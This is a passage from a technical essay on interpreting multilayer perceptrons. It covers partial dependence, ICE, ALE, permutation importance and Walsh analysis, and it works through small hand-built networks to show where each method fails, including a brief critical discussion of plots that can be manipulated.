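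Grisci and colleagues measure the separation between classes with the silhouette coefficient. For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its own class and b the average distance to the nearest other class. The point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the coefficient is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for compact, well-separated classes. It understates the separation in XOR, because each class is split between two opposite corners of the square. With many data points at each corner, a is about 0.71 and b is 1, so even perfect scores give a coefficient of only about 0.29 before the projection.

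A more serious weakness is that the scores usually come from the same class labels that the picture is supposed to separate. An input scores highly because its values differ between the classes in the data, and the weighting then stretches the data along that input. Some separation would therefore appear even if no input were related to the classes. Suppose a dataset has 100 points with 5,000 inputs of pure noise, and we split the points at random into two classes of 50. If we keep the 50 inputs whose averages differ most between the classes, the two class centres end up about four standard deviations apart, and only about one point in fifty is closer to the wrong centre.

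Grisci and colleagues have a synthetic dataset of this size, except that 50 of the 5,000 inputs are informative. Giving those 50 a weight of one and the rest zero did not clearly separate the classes. Weighting the inputs by their scores from ReliefF did, and so did using scores from a Kruskal-Wallis filter, which tests each input for a difference between the classes. The paper interprets this as the scores revealing "hidden" structure, but a picture that looks better than the one drawn with the right inputs is a reason for suspicion. Unequal weights on the 50 informative inputs may have helped, but chance is probably at least part of the explanation. At a significance level of 1%, about 50 of the 4,950 irrelevant inputs would pass a test for a difference between the classes, as many as there are informative ones.

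A picture can also be clear when the ranking of inputs behind it is flawed. Another synthetic dataset had a numerical output and 100 inputs, four of them relevant. The picture made from an MLP's scores sorted the data points neatly by output, but one relevant input scored 0.11, below an irrelevant input at 0.20.

Suwa and colleagues' results for their feature selection layers suggest the same conclusion. On gene measurements from 48 liver samples, the original layer raised the silhouette from 0.066 to 0.574. But when they repeated the training on slightly different parts of the data, the lists of 100 top-scoring genes shared, on average, the equivalent of only about 30 genes. They also compared two sets of scores for TabPFN, a pre-trained network of a different kind from an MLP. Both sets put about 29 of the 30 relevant inputs in the top 30, but one gave a silhouette of 0.316 and the other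 0.186. Equally good selections can evidently produce quite different pictures, depending on how the scores distribute weight across the inputs.

On a prostate cancer dataset with 115 samples and 12,647 genes, most of the nine scorers in the study by Grisci and colleagues failed to separate tumours from healthy tissue. Their most convincing use of the method was on the liver data, where one sample labelled as a tumour sat among the healthy ones under three different scorers. The scores could easily have pulled it towards the other tumours, so its position is better evidence than the separation of the other samples. Grisci and colleagues suggest that the sample was mislabelled or contaminated with healthy tissue.

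Computing the scores on one half of the data and drawing the other half should remove most of the separation due to chance. Grisci and colleagues did something similar when they trained a simple classifier on the weighted data and tested it on a third of the points. Scorers with higher silhouettes also did better on this test, but that supports the pictures only if the scores were also computed without the test points' labels.

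### The output against one input

Even a good projection does not show how the output changes when an input changes. To see that, the analyst has to vary the input and run the network again. The main difficulty is deciding how to treat the other inputs.

Lek's profile method, from 1996, sets them all to fixed values. The guide to the NeuralNetTools package on CRAN, the archive of software for the R language, gives the minimum, the 20th percentile and the maximum as examples. Each choice produces one curve:

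profile(v) = f(v, every other input at its chosen percentile)

where f is the network and v runs over the range of the input under study. In network A, the curve for x1 rises from 0 to 1 with the other inputs at their minimum and falls from 1 to 0 with them at their maximum. The crossing lines show that x1 takes part in an interaction. Since x2 and x3 move together, they do not show which of the two is responsible.

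Moving the other inputs together can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a different network outputs x1 when x2 and x3 differ, and 0 when they are equal. If x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, any shared percentile gives them the same value, so every profile of x1 is flat, although x1 affects the output in half the rows. Pizarroso and colleagues point out that the method may also show combinations of input values that never occur in the data. They describe a modification by Beck that groups the data points into clusters and holds the other inputs at the centre of each cluster.

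Partial dependence plots, which Friedman introduced in 2001, use the values that the other inputs take in the data. To get the height of the curve at v, the analyst sets the chosen input to v in every data point, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the network on all N altered points and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σi f(v, ci)

Here ci stands for the other inputs of data point i. For x1 in network A, the calculation is short:

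| Data points | Output with x1 set to 0 | Output with x1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four with x2 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four with x2 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This curve and the curve for x3 are both flat at 0.5, so partial dependence cannot distinguish an input that determines the output from one that never affects it.

The same thing happens with inputs that vary continuously. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 data points from the formula

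Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X3 is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and each input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The slope for X2 is therefore +5 for about half the points and −5 for the rest. They fitted a model made of decision trees, and its partial dependence on X2 was almost flat. An ordinary scatter plot of X2 against Y made the relationship obvious. They add that Friedman's original work had recommended the plot for inputs whose effect does not depend too strongly on the others.

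Their remedy, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, leaves out the averaging and draws one line for each data point:

ICEi(v) = f(v, ci)

For x1 in network A, four lines go from 0 to 1 and four go from 1 to 0, as in the first two rows of the table. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. Colouring the lines by x2 gives all the rising ones one colour and all the falling ones another, while colouring them by x3 leaves both colours in each group. The colouring therefore identifies x2 as the input that interacts with x1, which the profile method does not do.

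Goldstein and colleagues show how this works on house prices in districts of Boston, using a random forest. The partial dependence of the predicted price on the average age of the houses was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The ICE lines rose for some districts and fell for others, but they started at such different heights that this was hard to see. Subtracting each line's starting value made them all begin at zero, and they then spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the lines by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age where houses had more rooms than the median, and to fall elsewhere.

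ICE plots can also show that an input does not interact with the others. If the output is a function of x1 plus a function of the remaining inputs, the lines for x1 differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each line, and in this case the slope curves coincide. A partial dependence curve cannot show this, because parallel lines and crossing lines can have the same average.

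However, a thousand data points produce a thousand lines in an ICE plot. *VINE* (2019), a paper on displaying interactions, notes that this overplotting can obscure interesting curves and that ICE plots share the other weaknesses of partial dependence plots. For example, both can involve running the network on unrealistic data points, such as a six-room apartment with a floor area of 20 square metres.

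Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most such points by changing the input only slightly from its actual value. The procedure is:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of data points.
2. For each data point, run the network with the input at the upper end of its interval and again at the lower end, keeping the point's other inputs as they are, and subtract the second output from the first.
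3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average height over the data is zero.

If zk is the upper end of interval k and nk is the number of data points in it, the height of the curve at the end of interval m is

ALE(zm) = Σk≤m (1/nk) · Σi in k [f(zk, ci) − f(zk−1, ci)] − constant

The difference between ALE and partial dependence shows up when inputs are correlated. Suppose a network computes x1·x2, and in the data the two inputs are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The partial dependence of x1 is the straight line x1/2, because x2 averages 0.5 over the whole dataset. The ALE curve is x1²/2, up to a constant. It steepens to the right because a small change in x1 has more effect where x2 is large, which is also where x1 is large. Averaging the network's outputs at each value of x1 would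 give x1², which includes the effect of x2 as well. ALE avoids this by taking differences within each data point.

ALE still averages, so it does no better than partial dependence on network A. Because x1 has only two values, there is one interval, and the difference across it is +1 for half the points and −1 for the other half. These average to zero, so the ALE curve for x1 is flat at zero.

### Two inputs at a time

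Partial dependence extends to a pair of inputs. The analyst sets both to chosen values in every data point, averages the outputs, and draws the result as a surface or a coloured map. For x1 and x2 in network A, the surface has height 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and height 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it shows the complete function. If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the surface is shaped like a roof, rising from 0 at (0, 0) to a ridge of height 1 where x1 + x2 = 1, then sloping down to 0 at (1, 1).

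For a network that makes a yes-or-no decision, the useful part of this surface may be the decision boundary, the line where the answer changes. If network A switches the lamp on when its output is above 0.5, the boundary is two parallel lines, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, and the lamp is on in the band between them. The drawing explains Minsky and Papert's result geometrically, because a single threshold unit has only one straight boundary and cannot enclose a band.

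When a map shows two inputs, any remaining inputs still need values. On a map of x1 against x3, the lamp is on to the right of x1 = 0.5 when x2 is fixed at 0, and to the left when x2 is fixed at 1. If the analyst averages over x2 instead, the surface is flat at 0.5 and has no boundary. A single map of two inputs from a network with twenty can therefore be correct but give a poor idea of the decision at other values of the remaining inputs.

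Some interactions don't show up in any two-input average. Suppose the staircase has a third switch, each switch flips the lamp whatever the positions of the other two, and a new network predicts the lamp correctly. For any fixed positions of two switches, the lamp is on for one position of the third and off for the other, so all three two-input surfaces are flat at 0.5. ICE lines would still cross, showing that the input matters, but colouring them by any one other input would not separate the rising lines from the falling ones. Interactions this pure are probably rare in real data, but a weaker one of the same kind would also disappear from the averages.

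### Drawings of the weights and hidden units

All the plots so far treat the network as a function from inputs to output. The neural interpretation diagram, mentioned earlier, shows the weights inside the network as lines of different colour and thickness. In the version that the guide on CRAN describes, black lines stand for positive weights and grey lines for negative ones.

In Network A's tidy diagram, four equal black lines connect x1 and x2 to the two hidden units. A black line connects h1 to the output, and a grey line twice as thick connects h2 to the output. No line leaves x3. After training on real data, thin lines from x3 would probably appear, for the reasons given earlier, but readers could still see that they were thin.

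The drawing becomes harder to read as the network grows. A network with 50 hidden units and one output needs 300 lines for 5 inputs and 9,650 for 192 inputs. Most of these lines run between the same two columns of circles and cross one another. Leaving out the thin lines would tidy the drawing, but the many small weights they represent can add up to a large effect.

Thickness is also unreliable in a small diagram. Rescaling the weights around h1 as before makes the lines on one side of the unit ten times thicker and the line on the other side ten times thinner, without changing the network's output. The diagram is most useful for seeing which units are connected, although ordinary training usually leaves all of them connected.

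Another approach is to draw the input pattern that most excites a hidden unit. For a unit in the first hidden layer, finding this pattern requires no search because, among patterns of the same overall size, the one that excites the unit most is proportional to its weights. The pattern is easiest to draw when each input has a position, like a pixel in an image or an electrode on the scalp. Inputs such as age and water content have no natural position, so the best available drawing is a bar chart.

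Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, used such patterns to study MLPs that remove noise from images. The inputs were the 289 brightness values of a noisy patch of 17 by 17 pixels, and the outputs were the values of the cleaned patch. Each hidden layer had 2,047 units. In the network with one hidden layer, most of the patterns were readable as stripes at a particular angle and position, or as dots covering a few pixels. The rest were nearly uniform, and their units seem to respond to average brightness. These patterns looked like noise largely because the display had stretched each one to full contrast.

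Many first-layer patterns looked noisy or were hard to interpret in a network with two hidden layers, and they looked noisier still in a network with four. Yet the two-layer network removed noise better than the one-layer network, and the four-layer network did better still. Burger and colleagues conclude that patterns a person cannot interpret do not necessarily mean a worse network. Adding layers did not always help. With 511 units per layer and smaller patches, networks with four or five hidden layers started well but ended up worse than one with three.

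Within a single network, units with clearer patterns tended to be more useful. Burger and colleagues took their best network for one noise level, which had 3,072 units in the first hidden layer, and repeatedly disabled all but a different set of 1,500 of those units. The units kept in the more successful trials had clearer patterns on average. Someone who inspects only the clear patterns may therefore see many of the important units, but clarity is not a good basis for comparing two networks.

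Deeper hidden units respond to combinations of earlier units, so their weights no longer form a picture. Burger and colleagues instead used activation maximisation, which starts from a random patch and changes it in small steps to increase the unit's response, while limiting the overall size of the pattern. This produced recognisable features in the last hidden layer of the two-layer and four-layer networks, even though the weights of their first layer were unreadable. In the larger network, many of the patterns looked random, especially in the third hidden layer. The team also searched 6,768 photographs for the patches that excited each unit most, but these often did not clearly match the patterns from activation maximisation.

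Even a clear pattern does not show what the network does with it. In network A, h1 and h2 both respond most strongly when x1 and x2 are 1, but h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it. Burger and colleagues needed an experiment to find out how the one-layer network removes noise. They fed it pure noise, first with its activation function, tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and then without it. The output was less noisy than the input with tanh and noisier without it. Their explanation is that a strong image feature pushes the matching units onto the flat parts of the curve, where added noise hardly changes their values. The patterns show which features those are, but they do not show that the flattening removes the noise.

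### Why selection makes the plots feasible

Choosing a few inputs first makes these plots much more practical, because a network with n inputs has n one-input plots and n(n − 1)/2 two-input plots.

| Inputs | One-input plots | Two-input plots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 192 | 192 | 18,336 |

A person who spends a minute on each two-input plot would need ten minutes to view all the pairs of 5 inputs, just over three hours for 20 inputs, and about 306 hours for 192. With 1,000 data points and 20 values for each input, the computer must run the network 400,000 times to draw one partial dependence surface, which comes to 4 million runs for all the pairs of 5 inputs and over 7 billion for all the pairs of 192. Interactions among three inputs, like the one between the staircase switches, need even more plots, as 5 inputs form 10 groups of three and 192 inputs form 1,161,280.

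One of two ways to get from 192 inputs to five is to train a new network on five selected inputs and plot that network. Fifteen plots then cover every input and every pair. However, these plots describe the new network, which may use its inputs differently from the old one. For example, if the selection method dropped x2 from network A, the plots would correctly show that x1 has no effect on the new network.

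Alternatively, the analyst can keep the original network, rank its inputs by an importance score, and draw plots only for the top five. The other 187 inputs keep the values they have in the data. These plots describe the network actually in use, but no surface plot shows the interaction between a plotted input and an unplotted one. ICE plots can hint at such an interaction. The analyst can colour the lines for one input by each of the other four in turn. If the lines cross and no colouring separates the rising lines from the falling ones, the input may be interacting with one of the 187, or several inputs may be acting together.

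## What proofs and constructed counterexamples show

Every score and plot described so far uses either a network's weights or its outputs at particular points. Working through small networks by hand shows exactly how much this information leaves undetermined.

### Two networks with the same table

Network B has the same inputs as network A but different hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

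y = h1 + h2

In network B, h1 is 1 only when x1 is on and x2 is off, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is off and x2 is on. Both units are therefore 0 when x1 and x2 are equal, and exactly one is 1 when they differ, so the output matches network A's in all eight rows. The two networks compute this output differently, because no hidden unit in network A distinguishes the two cases where x1 and x2 differ.

Any method that uses only the outputs for binary inputs, such as permutation importance or SHAP, gives identical results for both networks. Garson's scores are also the same, at 50%, 50% and 0%. The connection-weight score for x1, however, is −1 in network A and 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0 in network B, and x2 has the same scores. In network B, this method therefore fails to distinguish x1 and x2, which determine the output, from x3, which has no effect on it.

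The networks also give different outputs for inputs between the binary values. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. This could matter if the sensors on both switches failed and a program filled in the missing readings with their average. Network A would then predict that the lamp is on, and network B that it is off.

Plots over the whole range from 0 to 1 show the difference. If both inputs are spread evenly over that range, the partial dependence curve for x1 starts and ends at 0.5 in both networks, but at x1 = 0.5 it is 0.75 in network A and 0.25 in network B. Each curve describes its own network correctly, and nothing in the binary training data favours either one.

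### Scores that change when the function does not

Garson's scores can also differ between two networks that agree on every possible input. Take the network

y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

where each input has its own hidden unit and all the weights are 1. The scores are 50% and 50%. Now multiply the weight into the first unit by 4 and divide its output weight by 4. As with the rescaling of h1 in network A, the output stays the same. But the first unit now has only 0.25 of a total output weight of 1.25, so the scores become 20% and 80%. A factor of 99 would make them 1% and 99%.

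Ranking the inputs by the sum of their absolute outgoing weights reverses the order, since x1 now has a weight of 4 and x2 a weight of 1. The two rankings put different inputs first, even though the network's output depends on both inputs in the same way. Connection weights avoid this particular problem because the product 4·0.25 is still 1.

The exact rescaling works for ReLU but not for the logistic function. Training with a penalty on squared weights also discourages such lopsided weights, because 4² + 0.25² is much larger than 1² + 1². Garson's scores are probably more meaningful for a network trained that way, but an analyst who doesn't know how the network was trained cannot rely on this.

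### Copied inputs and points that never occur

In the earlier example with a fourth input, x4, that always equals x1, the data provide no basis for choosing between the two copies, so random starting weights or noise in the training will determine which one a selection method picks. A person may still have a good reason to prefer one, for example if x1 is cheaper to measure.

The importance scores are just as arbitrary if the network keeps both inputs. Replace x1 in both hidden units with a·x1 + (1 − a)·x4. Whatever the value of a, this equals x1 on every data point, so the network makes no errors. The permutation importance of each copy, however, depends heavily on a:

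| Weights on x1 and x4 | Importance of x1 | Importance of x4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −2 | 1.375 | 1.125 |

The importance of x2 is 0.5 in every row. In the last row, both copies appear more than twice as important as x2, although x2 is just as necessary to the answer.

These numbers vary because shuffling x1 on its own creates points where x1 and x4 differ. The data contain no such points, so training did not constrain the network's output there. With weights of 3 and −2, for example, the network outputs −2 for x1 = 1, x4 = 0 and x2 = 1, which is far outside the range of the real outputs.

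Ordinary training would probably not produce the last row. Because x1 and x4 always have the same value, gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount at every step, so the weights keep only the small random difference they started with. Inputs that are nearly identical are less predictable, because their weights can diverge when the network fits the small differences between the inputs.

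### Permuting correlated inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this is a general problem with shuffling correlated inputs. In a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The importance score then depends partly on how the model extrapolates far from any training data.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten inputs, where the output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus slight noise. The first five inputs had equal weights. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then gave x1 and x2 a correlation parameter of 0.9. For the random forest and the neural network, permutation importance ranked these two above the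 other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. The ranking for the linear model was still correct. Hooker and Mentch prove that permutation importance in a fitted linear model depends only on the input's coefficient and spread, so correlation does not distort it.

In a simpler simulation, the output depended on x1 alone, and x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks, and their predictions differed from one another much more where x1 was high and x2 low, or the reverse, because the data had few or no points there. ICE lines likewise followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data but could depart from it elsewhere.

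The remedies either keep the altered points realistic or train a new model. Conditional permutation replaces x1 with values that are plausible given the other inputs. Retraining methods train a new model after removing x1, as in backward elimination with retraining, or after shuffling it. In the simulations, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order. But retraining requires a new model for each input, and conditional permutation requires a good estimate of how each input depends on the others, which is difficult to get when there are many inputs.

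They also differ in what they measure, which is how much an input adds to the information in the others. All of these methods give x1 and its copy x4 a score of zero, because a network can do without either one if it has the other, and because knowing x4 leaves only one plausible value for x1. Someone who drops every input with a score of zero would therefore lose both copies and could no longer predict the lamp. Hooker and Mentch consider removing pairs of inputs together and then retraining to be the most reliable check they know of. With 20 inputs, that means training 190 more networks.

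Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) still treat extrapolation as an open problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, they propose a conditional importance score, a version of ALE plots with restricted evaluation points, and a method based on "knockoffs", which are artificial inputs that imitate the correlations of the real ones. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

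A simpler precaution for ICE plots is to draw each line solid only where the data support it. Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts can attribute the effect of x2 to x1. When the two are correlated, the solid parts at high values of x1 come mostly from data points with high values of x2.

### Importance across equally good models

The table for the copied input also shows that models with the same accuracy can rely on an input to very different degrees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting this range instead of the score from one model. They define a model's reliance on an input as

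reliance = error with the input shuffled / error with the original data

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature's values does not change the error, and a reliance of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model.

In the copied-input example, suppose unpredictable noise in the lamp readings gives each of the four networks a mean squared error of 0.1. Reliance on x1 is then 1 for the network that uses only x4, 6 for the one that uses only x1, and 14.75 for the one with weights of 3 and −2. Larger weights would raise it, so the range has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the weights.

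The lower end is more informative because it shows that an accurate network can ignore x1, although it doesn't show that the network must then use x4. The definition also applies to groups of inputs. If the analyst shuffles x1 and x4 together so that they stay equal, the reliance is 6 for all four networks. The importance of the pair is therefore well defined, although how it divides between x1 and x4 is not.

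The main difficulty for MLPs is computing the range. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for a class of nonlinear regressions based on kernels, which measure similarity between data points. They call the problem open for neural networks, because even finding the network with the lowest training error is unsolved. An analyst can train many networks and report the highest and lowest scores, but the true range may be wider.

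Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not examine COMPAS itself, so they studied models that predicted its scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main predictive factors. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of their well-performing models relied on these factors as much as COMPAS does.

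### What a single score can say about a change

People often use an importance score for one prediction to guess what would happen if an input changed. For example, someone refused a loan may take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such guesses can be no better than chance for a large family of scores.

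The family consists of scores that are complete and linear. A score is complete if its values for all inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as do integrated gradients, which add up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference point to the data point.

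Three small networks, each with one input, show why the problem arises. The reference data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the data point to explain is x = 0.75. Because there is only one input, any complete score must equal the output at that point minus the average output.

| Network | Output at 0.75 | Average output | Score | As x rises from 0.75, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | rises |
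| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | stays the same |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | falls |

In all three networks, the score of 0.25 correctly measures how far the output is above average, but it does not indicate which way the output would move. The general proof uses the same idea. Given any behaviour near the data point and any desired score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs further from that point.

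They express the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a falling output, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. A test that detects every falling output with probability at least 90% will be wrong at least 90% of the time for some models with a rising output.

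The theorem assumes that the input can take a continuous range of values around the data point and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the point with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

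These assumptions exclude linear models, where most such scores identify the behaviour correctly. They also exclude network A with binary inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. Gradients are outside the family because they are not complete. They are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a much simpler class of functions, a·xⁿ − x, where a is random and n is fixed. Under their conditions, the sign of the score is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the functions. Failures also occur outside specially constructed networks. When the researchers trained networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes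 did much better on tabular data, but none of the methods did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that adding up scores for individual inputs cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It scores groups of inputs instead. Similarly, x1 and x4 had a well-defined importance only as a pair.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and running the network many times. Suppose we want to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and we assume that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect in one input. Checking ten inputs that may have to change together takes roughly 20,000 trials for a similar chance. An ICE line is a systematic version of the one-input check, so a reader can use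 a plot to answer a question about direction that a single score can't settle.

### Selectors that give away the answer

The selection methods described earlier choose one subset of inputs for the whole dataset. Other methods choose a different subset for each data point. They train two networks together. The selector receives all the inputs and picks which ones to reveal, and the predictor receives only those. Accurate predictions do not prove that the revealed inputs contain the reason for each answer.

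*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this conclusion can be wrong, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of input. In the XOR problem, the selector could work out y, then reveal x1 when y is 1 and x3 when y is 0. The predictor can then infer y from which input it receives and ignore that input's value. It is right every time with one input per data point, even when that input is the irrelevant x3.

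The selector can also omit an input that matters. Suppose the output equals x1 when x3 is 1 and x2 when x3 is 0. The selector can reveal x1 or x2 depending on x3, and the predictor can copy the value it receives. The explanation leaves out x3, although x3 determines which of the other two inputs the output equals. Jethani and colleagues describe this as missing control flow.

A separate predictor trained on randomly chosen subsets would reveal the encoding in the XOR example. The choice of a random subset carries no information about the data point, so this predictor's best answer from x1 or x3 alone is 0.5. Methods that select one subset for the whole dataset, such as stochastic gates and LassoNet, cannot encode information about individual data points in this way because the subset is the same for all of them.

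### Plots and pictures made to mislead

Plots can miss an input for reasons that have nothing to do with bad intentions. Suppose three sensors always report the same switch position, and a network outputs the majority reading:

y = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

where s is the sum of the three readings. The output depends entirely on the sensors. But changing one reading never changes the majority when the other two agree, so all the ICE lines and partial dependence curves are flat. The permutation importance of each sensor is zero as well.

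Someone who wanted to hide what a network does could exploit the same gap. Partial dependence plots run the network on many unrealistic points, so a designer can add units that respond only to those points and change the curve without affecting predictions on real data. Researchers have published examples of models that discriminate on real data while their plots look harmless. Others have changed a plot by altering the data it averages over, without changing the model.

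Images of hidden units have a similar weakness, since activation maximisation searches for patterns that need not resemble any data. Take network A with the exact copy x4 and change its first hidden unit to

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10·(x1 − x4))

The added term is zero on every data point, so the network's predictions do not change. But the weights into h1 are now 11 for x1, 1 for x2 and −10 for x4. A picture of the unit's preferred pattern would mainly show a contrast between x1 and x4, which never occurs in the data. In published demonstrations on image networks, researchers have made such pictures show almost anything they chose, with little effect on the networks' ordinary behaviour.

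These demonstrations required deliberate changes to the network or the data, so they are not evidence that most plots are false. They matter most when the person who supplies the plot benefits from a particular impression. Burger and colleagues also looked at the real data points that activate a unit most, which is a useful check because it involves no invented inputs.

### Why neither strategy identifies causes

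The indicator lights on the staircase predicted the lamp without controlling it. A common cause can likewise make an input predict an outcome that it does not affect. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 20% of the others. The drug might cause the difference, or it might do nothing, and people with a mild illness might be both more likely to take it and more likely to recover.

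The data can be identical in both worlds, so the same training run produces the same network, selected inputs and plots. Giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80% in the first world and leave it at 50% in the second. A randomised trial of the drug can distinguish the two worlds.

Feature selection can remove a true cause of the outcome. If a switch affects a lamp only through a relay, and the data include the relay's position, the switch adds no further information about the lamp. A good selection method will drop the switch, even though flipping it still changes the lamp. Selection may also keep a consequence of the outcome, such as a symptom of the disease that the network predicts, because consequences are often excellent predictors.

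With extra assumptions, the analysis can support a causal conclusion. A partial dependence plot uses the same averaging that statisticians use to adjust for common causes. Its curve shows the average causal effect of x1 if the network predicts accurately over the relevant range and the other inputs include every common cause of x1 and the outcome but no consequences of x1. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula that connects reliance on a binary input with its causal effects. But the analysis can't show whether any common causes are missing, so the person has to learn that from another source.

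### Walsh analysis

Some of the limits above apply only to certain methods. For networks with binary inputs, the whole function can be described, including the interactions that ordinary plots average away. *A Walsh Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron Function* (Swingler, 2014) proposed doing this with Walsh functions.

The method recodes each input as −1 or 1 and writes the network's output as a sum with one term for every subset of the inputs. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by the product of the inputs in that subset, up to a choice of sign. To find a coefficient, the analyst multiplies the network's output by the corresponding product for every possible combination of inputs and averages the results.

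For network A, with s1 and s2 as the recoded inputs, the result is

y = 0.5 − 0.5·s1·s2

Of the eight possible coefficients, only the constant and the one for the pair x1 and x2 are nonzero. So x1 and x2 interact, neither has an effect on its own, and x3 is irrelevant. For the lamp with three switches, the only nonzero coefficient apart from the constant is the one for all three switches together, an interaction that was invisible in every two-input surface.

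Swingler's *Opening the Black Box* gives a larger example of a network with 30 inputs, trained on a function that works on separate groups of five. The coefficients showed that inputs interacted within each group but not between groups. The analysis can also follow a network as it learns. When Swingler trained a network to measure the symmetry of a pattern, which depends only on pairs of inputs, the error fell sharply at about the point where the pair coefficients overtook the single-input ones. In another run, the single-input coefficients stayed dominant and the network remained stuck with a poor solution.

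A network with n inputs has 2ⁿ coefficients, so a full analysis is practical only for small networks. For larger networks, Swingler uses a random sample of input patterns to estimate only some of the coefficients, usually starting with those for single inputs. This can miss important interactions, which are harder to find when they involve more inputs.

He tried this on a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels. The single-input coefficients showed that it relied on only a few pixels for some digits, which suggested it would cope badly with noise. After he trained it with 10% of the pixels flipped at random, its accuracy rose from 89% to 93%, and the coefficients for several digits spread over more of the image.

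Swingler also used the single-input coefficients to reconstruct each network's outputs. The typical error was 0.17 for the original network and 0.32 for the one trained with noise. He takes this as a sign that the better network relies more on interactions. But these errors are hard to compare without knowing how much each network's outputs varied. If an output is close to zero for nearly all random patterns, a constant will reproduce it with a small error.

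Swingler deliberately samples random pixel patterns to learn how the network behaves outside its training data. Almost no random pattern of 784 pixels looks like a digit, so the coefficients mainly describe unrealistic inputs. The method also treats the network as a black box. Networks A and B have the same Walsh coefficients, so the analysis recovers the function completely without showing how the hidden units compute it.

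### Reading the hidden layer

To distinguish network A from network B on binary data, an analyst has to look at the hidden units. XNNTab, which Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, designed for tables of data, tries to describe what the last hidden layer represents. It starts with an ordinary trained MLP and adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the hidden layer's values as a list of new features, as few of them active at once as possible. If h is the list of hidden values, the autoencoder reconstructs it as

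ĥ = Mᵀ · ReLU(M·h + b)

where M is a table of trained weights, Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. The values inside the ReLU brackets, after the ReLU, are the new features. The method then has three more steps:

1. Retrain the MLP's output layer so that it works with the reconstructed values.
2. Combine the output layer with Mᵀ, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the new features.
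3. For each feature, collect the data points that activate it strongly and search for a simple rule that describes them.

In a dataset about income, for example, one feature's rule was that the person is unmarried, has less than a certain level of education and has at most a certain capital gain. Rules on the seven test datasets had at most three conditions. XNNTab was also about as accurate as the MLP it came from. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was never more than 0.001 below the MLP's, and on forest data it was 0.008 above.

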